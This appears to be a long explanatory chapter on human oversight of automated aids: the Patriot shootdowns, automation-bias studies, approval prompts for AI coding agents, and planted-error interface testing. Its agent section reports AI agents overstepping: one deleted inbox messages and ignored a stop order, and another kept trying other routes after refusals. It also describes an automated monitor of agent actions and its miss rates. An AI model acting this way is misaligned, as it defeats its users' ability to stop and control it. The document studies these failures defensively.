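In Zhang and colleagues' view, transparency makes responsibility clearer. Operators often remain responsible for what an autonomous ship does, and if they cannot understand or explain its decisions, it is hard to hold anyone to account fairly. Hiding the reasons would leave operators open to blame, without the means to avoid the error or to show afterwards that the aid had misled them.

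Both arguments can be right, because a system can display a reason without giving the operator a fair chance to use it. The risk that Puscas describes is greatest when each extra line on the screen gives the manufacturer legal protection but takes the operator time to read. The manufacturer then has an incentive to show far more than the calculation at the start of this section would justify.

One safeguard is to record what each explanation contained, how long it was on the screen, and how many other decisions were waiting. Investigators could then show other trained operators the same screen for the same amount of time. If most of them also approve the foggy square, the service should change the display before it disciplines the operator who was on shift.

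## Placing approvals, vetoes and second checks

Reading an explanation takes time, and the system may act before the operator finishes. Designers therefore have to decide which actions need a person's approval, what happens if the person doesn't answer, and who or what checks the answer.

### Consent and veto

An operator can control a system by consent, where it acts only after the operator says yes, or by veto, where it acts unless the operator says no before a deadline. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, offers both. In one mode, the software ranks threats and a person decides whether to fire. In another, the system fires by itself at anything that meets set conditions, unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe nearly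 identical modes in Aegis, the US Navy's system.

In practice, approvals and vetoes differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the search operator reviews 80% of the aid's 200 recommendations in time and, of those, accepts all the right ones and rejects half the wrong ones.

| | Wrong recommendations carried out | Right recommendations left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 4 | 38 |
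| Veto | 6 | 0 |

Under veto, the system carries out the two wrong recommendations that the operator never saw, while under consent it delays 38 right ones. Consent is therefore better if one wrong action does more harm than 19 delays. That is surely the case when the action is marking a square as searched. It is probably not the case when the action is sending home an aircraft that is nearly out of fuel, and an incoming missile leaves no time for delay.

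Consent requires the operator to decide on every action, including the 190 that need no correction. Veto removes most of those decisions, but the system sets the pace. The search operator, who takes 100 seconds over an average recommendation, could not check most of them within the 30 seconds that Cummings and Mitchell allowed for a veto, even with an empty queue. A veto gives the operator control only if the window is long enough to notice the proposal, understand it and object.

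### Two Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board judged the software's rules too broad for the threat from Iraq, since they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, most likely because of a power fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

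The crew had few ways to check the classification. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not easily compare their picture with other units'. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

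On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had become wary after the loss of the Tornado and kept the launchers on standby, but left the system in automatic mode. When the apparent missile approached, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and the system fired. Standby had in effect required a person's approval before the system could fire. The order removed that requirement and left only a veto that nobody had time to use. This was also a mode error, because readying the launchers would have been a harmless precaution if the system had needed a person to fire.

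Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues quote, made automatic mode the default because crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft.

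John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, put much of the blame on training. Automation had taken over the routine work and left people with the rare, ambiguous cases, which demand more expertise, but the Army had trained crews mainly in drills. By his account, requiring an undertrained crew to approve each shot offers little more protection than a fully automatic system. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust in the system, although analysts have since disputed how many missiles it hit.

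Hawley's diagnosis fits the general pattern, but the Tornado case is a doubtful example of automation bias, because the crew had only a minute to act and almost nothing on the screen contradicted the alarming label. Better judgement might have led them to wait, but a working link to another unit would have given them a reason to do so.

### The same software under Navy rules

The Navy governs Aegis differently. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and can do so by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for querying aircraft may be faulty. But it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives, so the warning doesn't make the default any safer.

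Kahn and colleagues use the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew reported a climbing airliner as descending, to show that favouring human judgement has its own risks. Comparing the two services shows that organizations can buy similar software and give its operators very different jobs. It cannot show which service's policy is safer, because the comparison rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, with no count of how often each system correctly held fire.

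### When the evidence was there to see

Laboratory experiments can test automation bias more strictly, because researchers know what evidence people had. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

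Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, and about two thirds later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

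These are severe tests because the researchers planted the errors. In a 2012 review of research, mostly on medical software, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt found a more moderate effect, with wrong advice raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Practice with failures seems to help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who had seen an aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it might. Some of those who had seen it fail still followed a wrong diagnosis. If the British board was right about their training, the Patriot crews had neither seen the system report false missiles in training nor been told that it might.

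### Making people think first

Designers can also delay the advice so that the operator thinks first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask for the advice, but these designs were unpopular. People still followed some wrong suggestions under every design, and the benefit went mainly to those who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

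Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In signal detection terms, deciding first seems to have changed their bias more than their sensitivity. That shift could still be useful for a decision such as marking a square as searched, where a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no.

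The delay a measure adds depends on how many decisions it covers. If the search operator had to pause for 30 seconds before each of the 200 recommendations, the pauses would take 100 minutes of the shift, and the average wait in the queue would rise from just under four minutes to about twenty. Asking "Could the camera see the water?" before each of the 60 recommendations that mark squares would take five seconds each time, or five minutes in total, and add about 15 seconds to the average wait. The question also makes the operator look at the camera picture, which a pause only allows.

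### Two people reading one screen

Adding a second person may not reduce errors. In a 2000 study of students, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two people made about as many errors with an automated aid as one did. Professional pilots flying in pairs did no better in a later study. This is probably because both people see the same advice, so their judgments aren't independent.

Several sources can also agree without settling the question. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts and the snipers' reports were different kinds of evidence, so this was a better check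 than two people reading one screen. But the intercepts could not identify the people in a particular spot, and they may have led everyone to expect an enemy there. Asking "Where are all our own people?" would have tested the decision differently. Ramos thinks software that spots contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, though he wants people to keep the final decision.

A designer can make a second check more independent by changing who does it, what data they use or what question they answer. These options differ greatly for the foggy square 14.

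| Second check | What changes | Could it catch the fog? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague approves the same green map | The person | No, because the map doesn't show fog |
| A colleague judges the camera picture before learning the operator's answer | The person and the data on screen | Yes, if they recognize the fog |
| Software compares the search time with satellite weather images | The data | Yes, unless the patch of fog is too small |
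| A colleague lists the squares where searchers could most easily have missed the boat | The person and the question | Only if they can see how the aircraft searched each square |

A designer can test a proposed second check by listing the ways the first check could be wrong and asking what the second checker would see differently in each case. If the second checker would see nothing different, the check adds little beyond another approval.

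### Approving what an AI agent does

Software agents now ask for consent in ordinary office work. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can stop for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure how carefully people review, researchers have to plant requests that should be refused. Anthropic reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one ordinary request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

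Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Developers may be more careful with their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even so, the result is far too low for a designer to count the requests as a check.

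The automated check, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also provide a rare direct measure of how much the testers' errors overlapped with the model's. The model missed 116 commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught six. The commands the model missed were evidently harder for people too, so a person placed after it would have removed only about 5% of the remaining risk.

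Anthropic tried to keep this model independent of the agent it checks. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanation of why those actions are safe. It performed worse when Anthropic included that explanation and the results of earlier actions. The same principle would favour showing a human reviewer the camera picture before the aid's reasons. However, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

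### What experience changes

As users gain experience, they choose to be asked for approval less often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) adds, from the same research, that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from consent to something like veto, in which they watch and step in. The safety of this approach depends on whether they notice trouble before a command runs, and a command can finish in less than a second.

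Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was similar among those who carefully review the agent's code (61%) and those who don't (67%). It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people look closely. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they could have needed to do because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

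Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This is only a correlation in self-reported behaviour, but it suggests that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to read.

### Asking about every step, or only some

If long runs of approval requests wear people down, asking only about consequential actions should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

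| How the system decided when to ask | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model sent approval requests for all seven unrequested actions, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. Cutting the requests from 18 to ten saved some time, but people did not become more careful with those that remained. The difference between 60% and 54% could easily be due to chance. A session with only 18 actions was probably too short to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about an eight-hour shift.

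Users who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system asked, they approved two thirds of the actions they had not requested, compared with 40% among people who were asked every time. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan did not test this. She also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as going too far but would probably do little harm.

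Asking about fewer steps therefore seems worthwhile mainly because it saves time and avoids fatigue. It is not enough by itself, because even the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment approved five out of six dangerous commands. The content of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a short installation script looks routine even if the script deletes a folder.

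A request that reads "Delete 214 files, 30 of them with no backup" would give the user a better chance of catching a mistake. Asking earlier might also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those plans are probably rejected over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. However, a plan can't cover everything an agent might later do, so the few irreversible steps still need their own approval requests.

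### Limits, undo and delay

Limiting where an agent can act makes many approval requests unnecessary. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which agents help scientists run computations. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but has to ask before it writes anywhere else or submits a computation. The designers chose this boundary partly because a change outside those folders could alter the agent's own permissions.

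Software has to enforce a limit, since an agent can ignore an instruction. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even an enforced limit covers only where an agent acts. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted folders but did more than anyone had asked. One said that the agent kept trying other routes after several refusals. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, such as publishing a file, as well as the specific command.

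If an action can be undone, the check can come after it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. Some actions are then blocked, harmless ones go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Undo protects people only if somebody discovers the error in time, so an undo button needs lasting evidence beside it, such as the hatching on the search map.

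A designer can add a delay before an act that nobody can undo. Suppose that 2% of decisions to call off a search are mistakes and that an hour spent reviewing the worst-seen squares would catch half of them. The delay would then prevent one mistake in every hundred decisions, and each delay would take an hour of everyone's time. If the coordinator spent that hour looking at the same green map, the delay would prevent none. For the Tornado, even a short pause might have produced new evidence, because the software was still tracking the aircraft. But if the label had been right, pausing could have killed the battery's crew.

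### When the reviewer is busiest

Most systems that choose which actions to ask a human about consider only the risk of the action. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) argues that they should also consider how much attention the reviewer has left. Its example is a sailor on a submarine who tracks other vessels, helps plan the use of weapons and watches for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand computers and devices. AI software investigates suspicious events and writes its reasoning for the sailor to review. Many alerts are about faults that nobody can fix at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore the display.

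Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. The software would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself. For a serious alert, it would show the sailor only the riskiest step in the chain of reasoning. If the submarine had a communications link, it could pass doubtful cases to experts on shore. A link also gives attackers a way in, so the software would lower its threshold for raising an alert while the link was active.

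This is a proposal with no measured results. Its central claim is that these data predict how well people review alerts, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. The design avoids the body sensors that other adaptive systems need. However, it is risky because the software would hide the most alerts when the crew is busiest, which is also when an intrusion could do the most damage. The design includes two safeguards against this. The software would keep every alert it handled alone for later audit, and it would sometimes send the sailor a routine case to review so that they stay in practice. The search service could copy the second safeguard with little extra work by asking the operator to judge a few squares a day without any recommendation.

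### Rechecking targets after Minab

The changes to American targeting after the strike on the school at Minab test these ideas at a much larger scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a second check that already existed, called target vetting, which examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and nobody has said publicly whether commanders used it before the strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already ended another safeguard in 2025, a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

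In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. By September, however, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven targeting software, according to Bloomberg reporting retold in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike, though commanders still make the decision to strike.

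The new AI check's independence depends on the data it uses. It could detect a school missing from the old entry if it compares the target with recent public maps or images. If it only searches the military's own databases, it will find the same wrong entry and may make the reviewers more confident in it. Public descriptions suggest that it does some of both. The check also runs inside Maven, the software that staff use to plan the strikes, so a fault in how Maven matches a building to its records could affect both the plan and the check. No published test shows how many wrong targets the check catches.

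People also need time to read the flags. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the first day's pace of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. If the software flagged 5% of them and each flag took an analyst half an hour, a day's flags would take 25 hours. At 50%, they would take 250 hours, and analysts would be under strong pressure to click through them. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the people behind such systems may already be unable to keep up.

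Another weakness is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A correct warning in Maven might stop one strike, but unless somebody also corrects the database entry, the next planner will start from the same mistake. The analyst's note of 2019 likewise left the old entry for Minab in place.

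## Testing the interface before and during use

The Pentagon could measure how well Maven's new check works by planting wrong entries in a copy of the database and seeing which ones the software and the analysts find. The rescue service can test its search interface the same way before anyone relies on it.

A smooth demonstration followed by a questionnaire cannot show that an interface is unsafe. To do that, a test must include errors that operators could miss and have a pass mark that the service sets before the first shift.

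### A shift with planted errors

The operators in the test should have the same training and mix of experience as those who will do the job. The interface's designers are poor substitutes because they know what it leaves out. Each operator works a full eight-hour shift in a simulator, including quiet hours and a peak when bad weather brings radio calls, early fuel stops and doubtful recommendations at the same time.

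The testers plant errors in three places.

| Where the error is | Example | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Aircraft 3's fuel reading has stuck at 40% | The aircraft can no longer get home |
| A recommendation | The aid proposes to mark a foggy square as searched | The aircraft leave that part of the sea |
| The operator's own earlier input | Two digits of the boat's position have changed places since the operator typed them | The aid redraws the drift area and moves the aircraft |

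An attentive operator must be able to find evidence of each planted error, such as a fuel reading that never falls or the original radio message. If there is none, the service can reject the interface without running the test.

Testers should tell operators beforehand that a shift may contain errors of any kind, but not how many or where. They should also explain the altered inputs afterwards, since people may reasonably resent being blamed for a mistake that somebody else inserted.

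The main result is the share of planted errors that operators catch before the errors take effect. The average time to catch an error is less useful because it leaves out missed errors. Suppose operators using one interface catch four errors in ten, after 20 seconds on average, and operators using another catch eight in ten, after 45 seconds on average. The first interface looks faster, but perhaps only because its operators missed the harder errors. A fairer comparison is the share caught within 30 seconds, one minute and so on, up to the point when the errors take effect.

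Averages across operators can also mislead. If 30 operators together reject 80% of wrong recommendations, each may be rejecting about eight in ten, or 24 may be rejecting all ten and the other six none. The first pattern suggests that the display needs work, while the second suggests a problem with training or selection, in which case the service would want to identify the six operators.

The simulation should also include the later checks by the next shift and the coordinator, and testers should score these checks only on errors the operator missed.

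### Two interfaces with the same accuracy

Suppose 30 operators work one shift with each of two interfaces, half of them starting with A and half with B. They make 6,000 decisions with each interface, 5,700 on right recommendations and 300 on wrong ones.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 5,586 (98%) | 5,466 (95.9%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 120 (40%) | 240 (80%) |
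| Decisions right | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.80 | 2.58 |
| Bias (c) | −1.15 | −0.45 |

For interface A, the hit rate H is 0.98 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.60, so

d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.60) = 2.05 − 0.25 = 1.80

c = −½ (2.05 + 0.25) = −1.15

For interface B, H is 0.959 and F is 0.20, so

d′ = 1.74 + 0.84 = 2.58

c = −½ (1.74 − 0.84) = −0.45

In an average shift, an operator with interface B wrongly accepts two recommendations instead of six, and needlessly refuses about eight instead of four. The totals are the same, so B is better whenever a wrong acceptance does more harm than a needless refusal.

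Sensitivity and bias also show how much training could improve operators' performance with interface A. If training made operators more suspicious, so that their bias matched the −0.45 of interface B, but left their sensitivity at 1.80, the formulas imply that they would reject about 67% of wrong recommendations and refuse about 17 right ones a shift. Rejecting 80% of wrong recommendations with only eight needless refusals a shift requires higher sensitivity, which probably means better evidence on the screen.

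A much smaller test could not distinguish between the two interfaces. If one operator rejected four of ten wrong recommendations with A and eight of ten with B, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

### What workload scores miss

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. In the original version, they also choose which scale mattered more in each of the 15 pairs, and those choices set each scale's weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings. Here are invented ratings from two operators after the same shift.

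| Scale | Checks every camera picture | Accepts nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 25 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 10 |
| Effort | 65 | 20 |
| Frustration | 35 | 10 |
| **Average** | **45** | **17.5** |

The second operator reports less work because they did less. They also rate their performance as nearly perfect because nobody has told them about the foggy square, and that rating lowers their workload score further. A designer who chose the interface with the lowest workload score could therefore choose the one that most discourages checking.

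Low scores can also come from boredom, or from problems the operator never noticed. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the longest delays came when nobody had noticed that an aircraft needed help, and operators don't feel burdened by a problem they haven't noticed. They also fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so one rating for an eight-hour shift can hide a very difficult fifteen minutes.

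A secondary task measures spare attention more directly. The operator might press a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower presses suggest a heavier main task. But the extra task adds to the load it is meant to measure, and some people protect their score on it by neglecting the real work. It can also keep a bored operator alert, which would hide the problem that the quiet hours are meant to reveal. Tasks that are already part of the shift work better. For example, the service could time how quickly operators answer routine radio calls.

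Testers can record physiological signs, such as heart rate, pupil size and eye movements, without asking the operator questions. Zhang and colleagues' review of autonomous ships also includes two ways of monitoring the brain: EEG, which records electrical activity, and fNIRS, which uses light to track blood oxygen. These readings can show when load rose during a shift, which a questionnaire at the end cannot. However, fear, caffeine, movement and room lighting can also change them. Heart rate may rise because the operator has spotted the fog or because a senior officer has walked in, and it may stay low even when the operator has missed everything.

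### Asking operators what they know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests operators' knowledge against the facts. At unpredictable moments, the simulation freezes, the screens go blank and the operator answers questions such as these:

- Perception: which aircraft has the least spare flying time?
- Comprehension: which green squares did no camera see clearly?
- Projection: where will there be a gap in the search in 20 minutes?

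The simulator's records supply the right answers. An operator who has been accepting everything may do well on the first question and badly on the second, which would show the designer what the map does not make clear.

The freezes interrupt the work, though Endsley's own early tests found little effect on performance. It is harder to get around the fact that operators must answer from memory when the screen is blank. An operator who has forgotten a fuel level but can find it in half a second is not badly informed. A variant by Francis Durso and colleagues addresses this by leaving the screen on and timing the answer. In both methods, the questions can teach operators what to watch, so an operator asked twice about fog may look for it for the rest of the shift.

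Self-ratings are quicker. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people answer ten questions after a task, about the demands of the situation, the attention they had available to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The overall score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

Because the score subtracts demand, an operator who misses a problem can score as more aware than one who notices it. Suppose the careful operator rates understanding at 18, supply at 24 and demand at 18, for a score of 24. The careless operator never noticed the fog, so the shift seemed simpler. They rate understanding at 21, supply at 24 and demand at 12, for a score of 33.

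Results from Wang and colleagues show how hard such ratings are to interpret. People monitoring a simulated drone had an average SART score of about 16 with the screens alone and about 21.5 with the screens off and only the vibrating vest. The vest may have made the converging drones easier to locate. After each trial, people reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. The accuracy of those reports could have shown whether it did, but the published results contain only the ratings.

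SART also overlaps with NASA-TLX. In the same experiment, people's ratings of demand correlated with their workload ratings in all six conditions (from 0.55 to 0.90). Wang and colleagues cite a study of licensed control-room operators in which the ratings of demand and supply measured much the same thing as three of the workload scales, while the ratings of understanding measured something different. A designer who reports low workload and high awareness as two successes may therefore be counting one success twice, so it is safer to report understanding on its own.

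Even a good measure of awareness cannot replace a count of the errors that operators catch. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. The other measures are most useful for diagnosis. If operators miss the foggy square, for example, SAGAT can help show whether they never saw the fog or saw it but didn't understand what it meant for the search.

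### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the operators catch all 300 wrong recommendations. The true miss rate may still not be zero. If operators miss a fraction p of errors, and each trial is independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A true miss rate of 1 in 100 would therefore produce a perfect result about one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a convenient rule for the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

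p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rescue service's operators face ten wrong recommendations a shift over three shifts a day, or 10,950 a year. Even though they caught every wrong recommendation in the test, their true miss rate could still be 1%, which would let about 110 through each year.

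The rule also assumes independent trials. If the testers wrote ten errors and showed the same ten to all 30 operators, they have good evidence about those ten errors but little about any others. In the worst case, the result of each trial depends only on which error is shown, so the test amounts to ten trials and the limit is about 26%. The service will often learn more by spending its budget on a wider variety of errors than on more operators.

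Rejecting an interface takes far less evidence than approving one. Suppose the service requires a miss rate of no more than 1%, and operators miss three of the first 20 planted errors. If the interface met the requirement, operators would miss that many only about one time in 1,000, so the testers can stop the test and send the interface back to the designers.

### Why rare errors get through

Planting more errors in each shift would save money, but it would probably make the interface look better than it is, because people find common problems more reliably than rare ones. If half of the recommendations were wrong, testers would need three shifts instead of 30 to present 300 errors.

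In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Both habits are usually efficient, since most images contain no target.

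Looking for a tool in a picture is simpler than judging advice, so these percentages should not go into a safety calculation. But the pattern fits the experiments in which people examined advice less closely when they expected it to be right, so planted errors should be about as common as real ones.

This becomes impractical for very rare errors. An error that affects one recommendation in 10,000 would appear about once in 50 shifts. Testers can instead give each operator a single surprise late in a normal shift, since a second would no longer be a surprise. If all 30 operators catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule. No practical test can show that people will reliably catch a rare error with catastrophic results, so the designer has to make the action reversible or find a check that doesn't depend on somebody paying attention.

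### Watching the interface in use

Real shifts supply far more decisions than any test, and the software can record them without interrupting anyone. Recording what operators do is better than asking how much they trust the aid. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that Army aviators' ratings of trust did not predict how much they used automation.

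The number of times operators override the aid is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations they accept. Operators reject about eight recommendations a shift with interface A and about 16 with interface B, so a manager might conclude that B annoys people or that they distrust it. Checking the rejections would not settle the matter, because about half are correct with both interfaces. But among the recommendations that operators accept, about 31 in every 1,000 are wrong with A and 11 with B. Somebody therefore has to check a random sample of accepted recommendations against the original camera pictures. Checking ten a shift would give a sample of 1,000 in a little over a month.

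Response times are easier to collect. If an operator needs at least five seconds to open and look at a camera picture, an approval after one second means they did not look. A gradual fall over several months is harder to interpret, since the operator may have become skilled or stopped checking. Planted errors can reveal which. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. Similarly, the search software could occasionally propose marking a foggy square, then cancel the mark if the operator agreed. These tests would also give operators practice, and a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones later. An operator might dismiss a real oddity as another test, so the software must require the same response to both.

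Near misses, such as a foggy square that the next shift happens to notice, show which later checks work and what evidence they used. The number of near misses is a poor measure of safety because it depends on people's willingness to report them. If a service punishes whoever approved the square, people will soon report very few.

Any substantial update to the aid or the display weakens the earlier evidence. If an update makes the aid right 99% of the time instead of 95%, operators will encounter two errors a shift instead of ten and may become worse at spotting them. The service should repeat at least part of the planted-error test before installing the update.

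### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to have interfaces that let people oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The Act excludes purely military systems, but it treats AI for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, so a search aid might fall under it.

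These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. One reason was the lack of technical standards. A system that follows the official standards counts as complying with the rules they cover, so the standards could set the passing thresholds that Article 14 lacks. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

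The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and that testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a set timeframe.

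The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes this judgment as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate autonomously, so a person does not have to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticized the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

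The wording may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Congress was also considering new rules in the summer of 2026, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their prospects uncertain.

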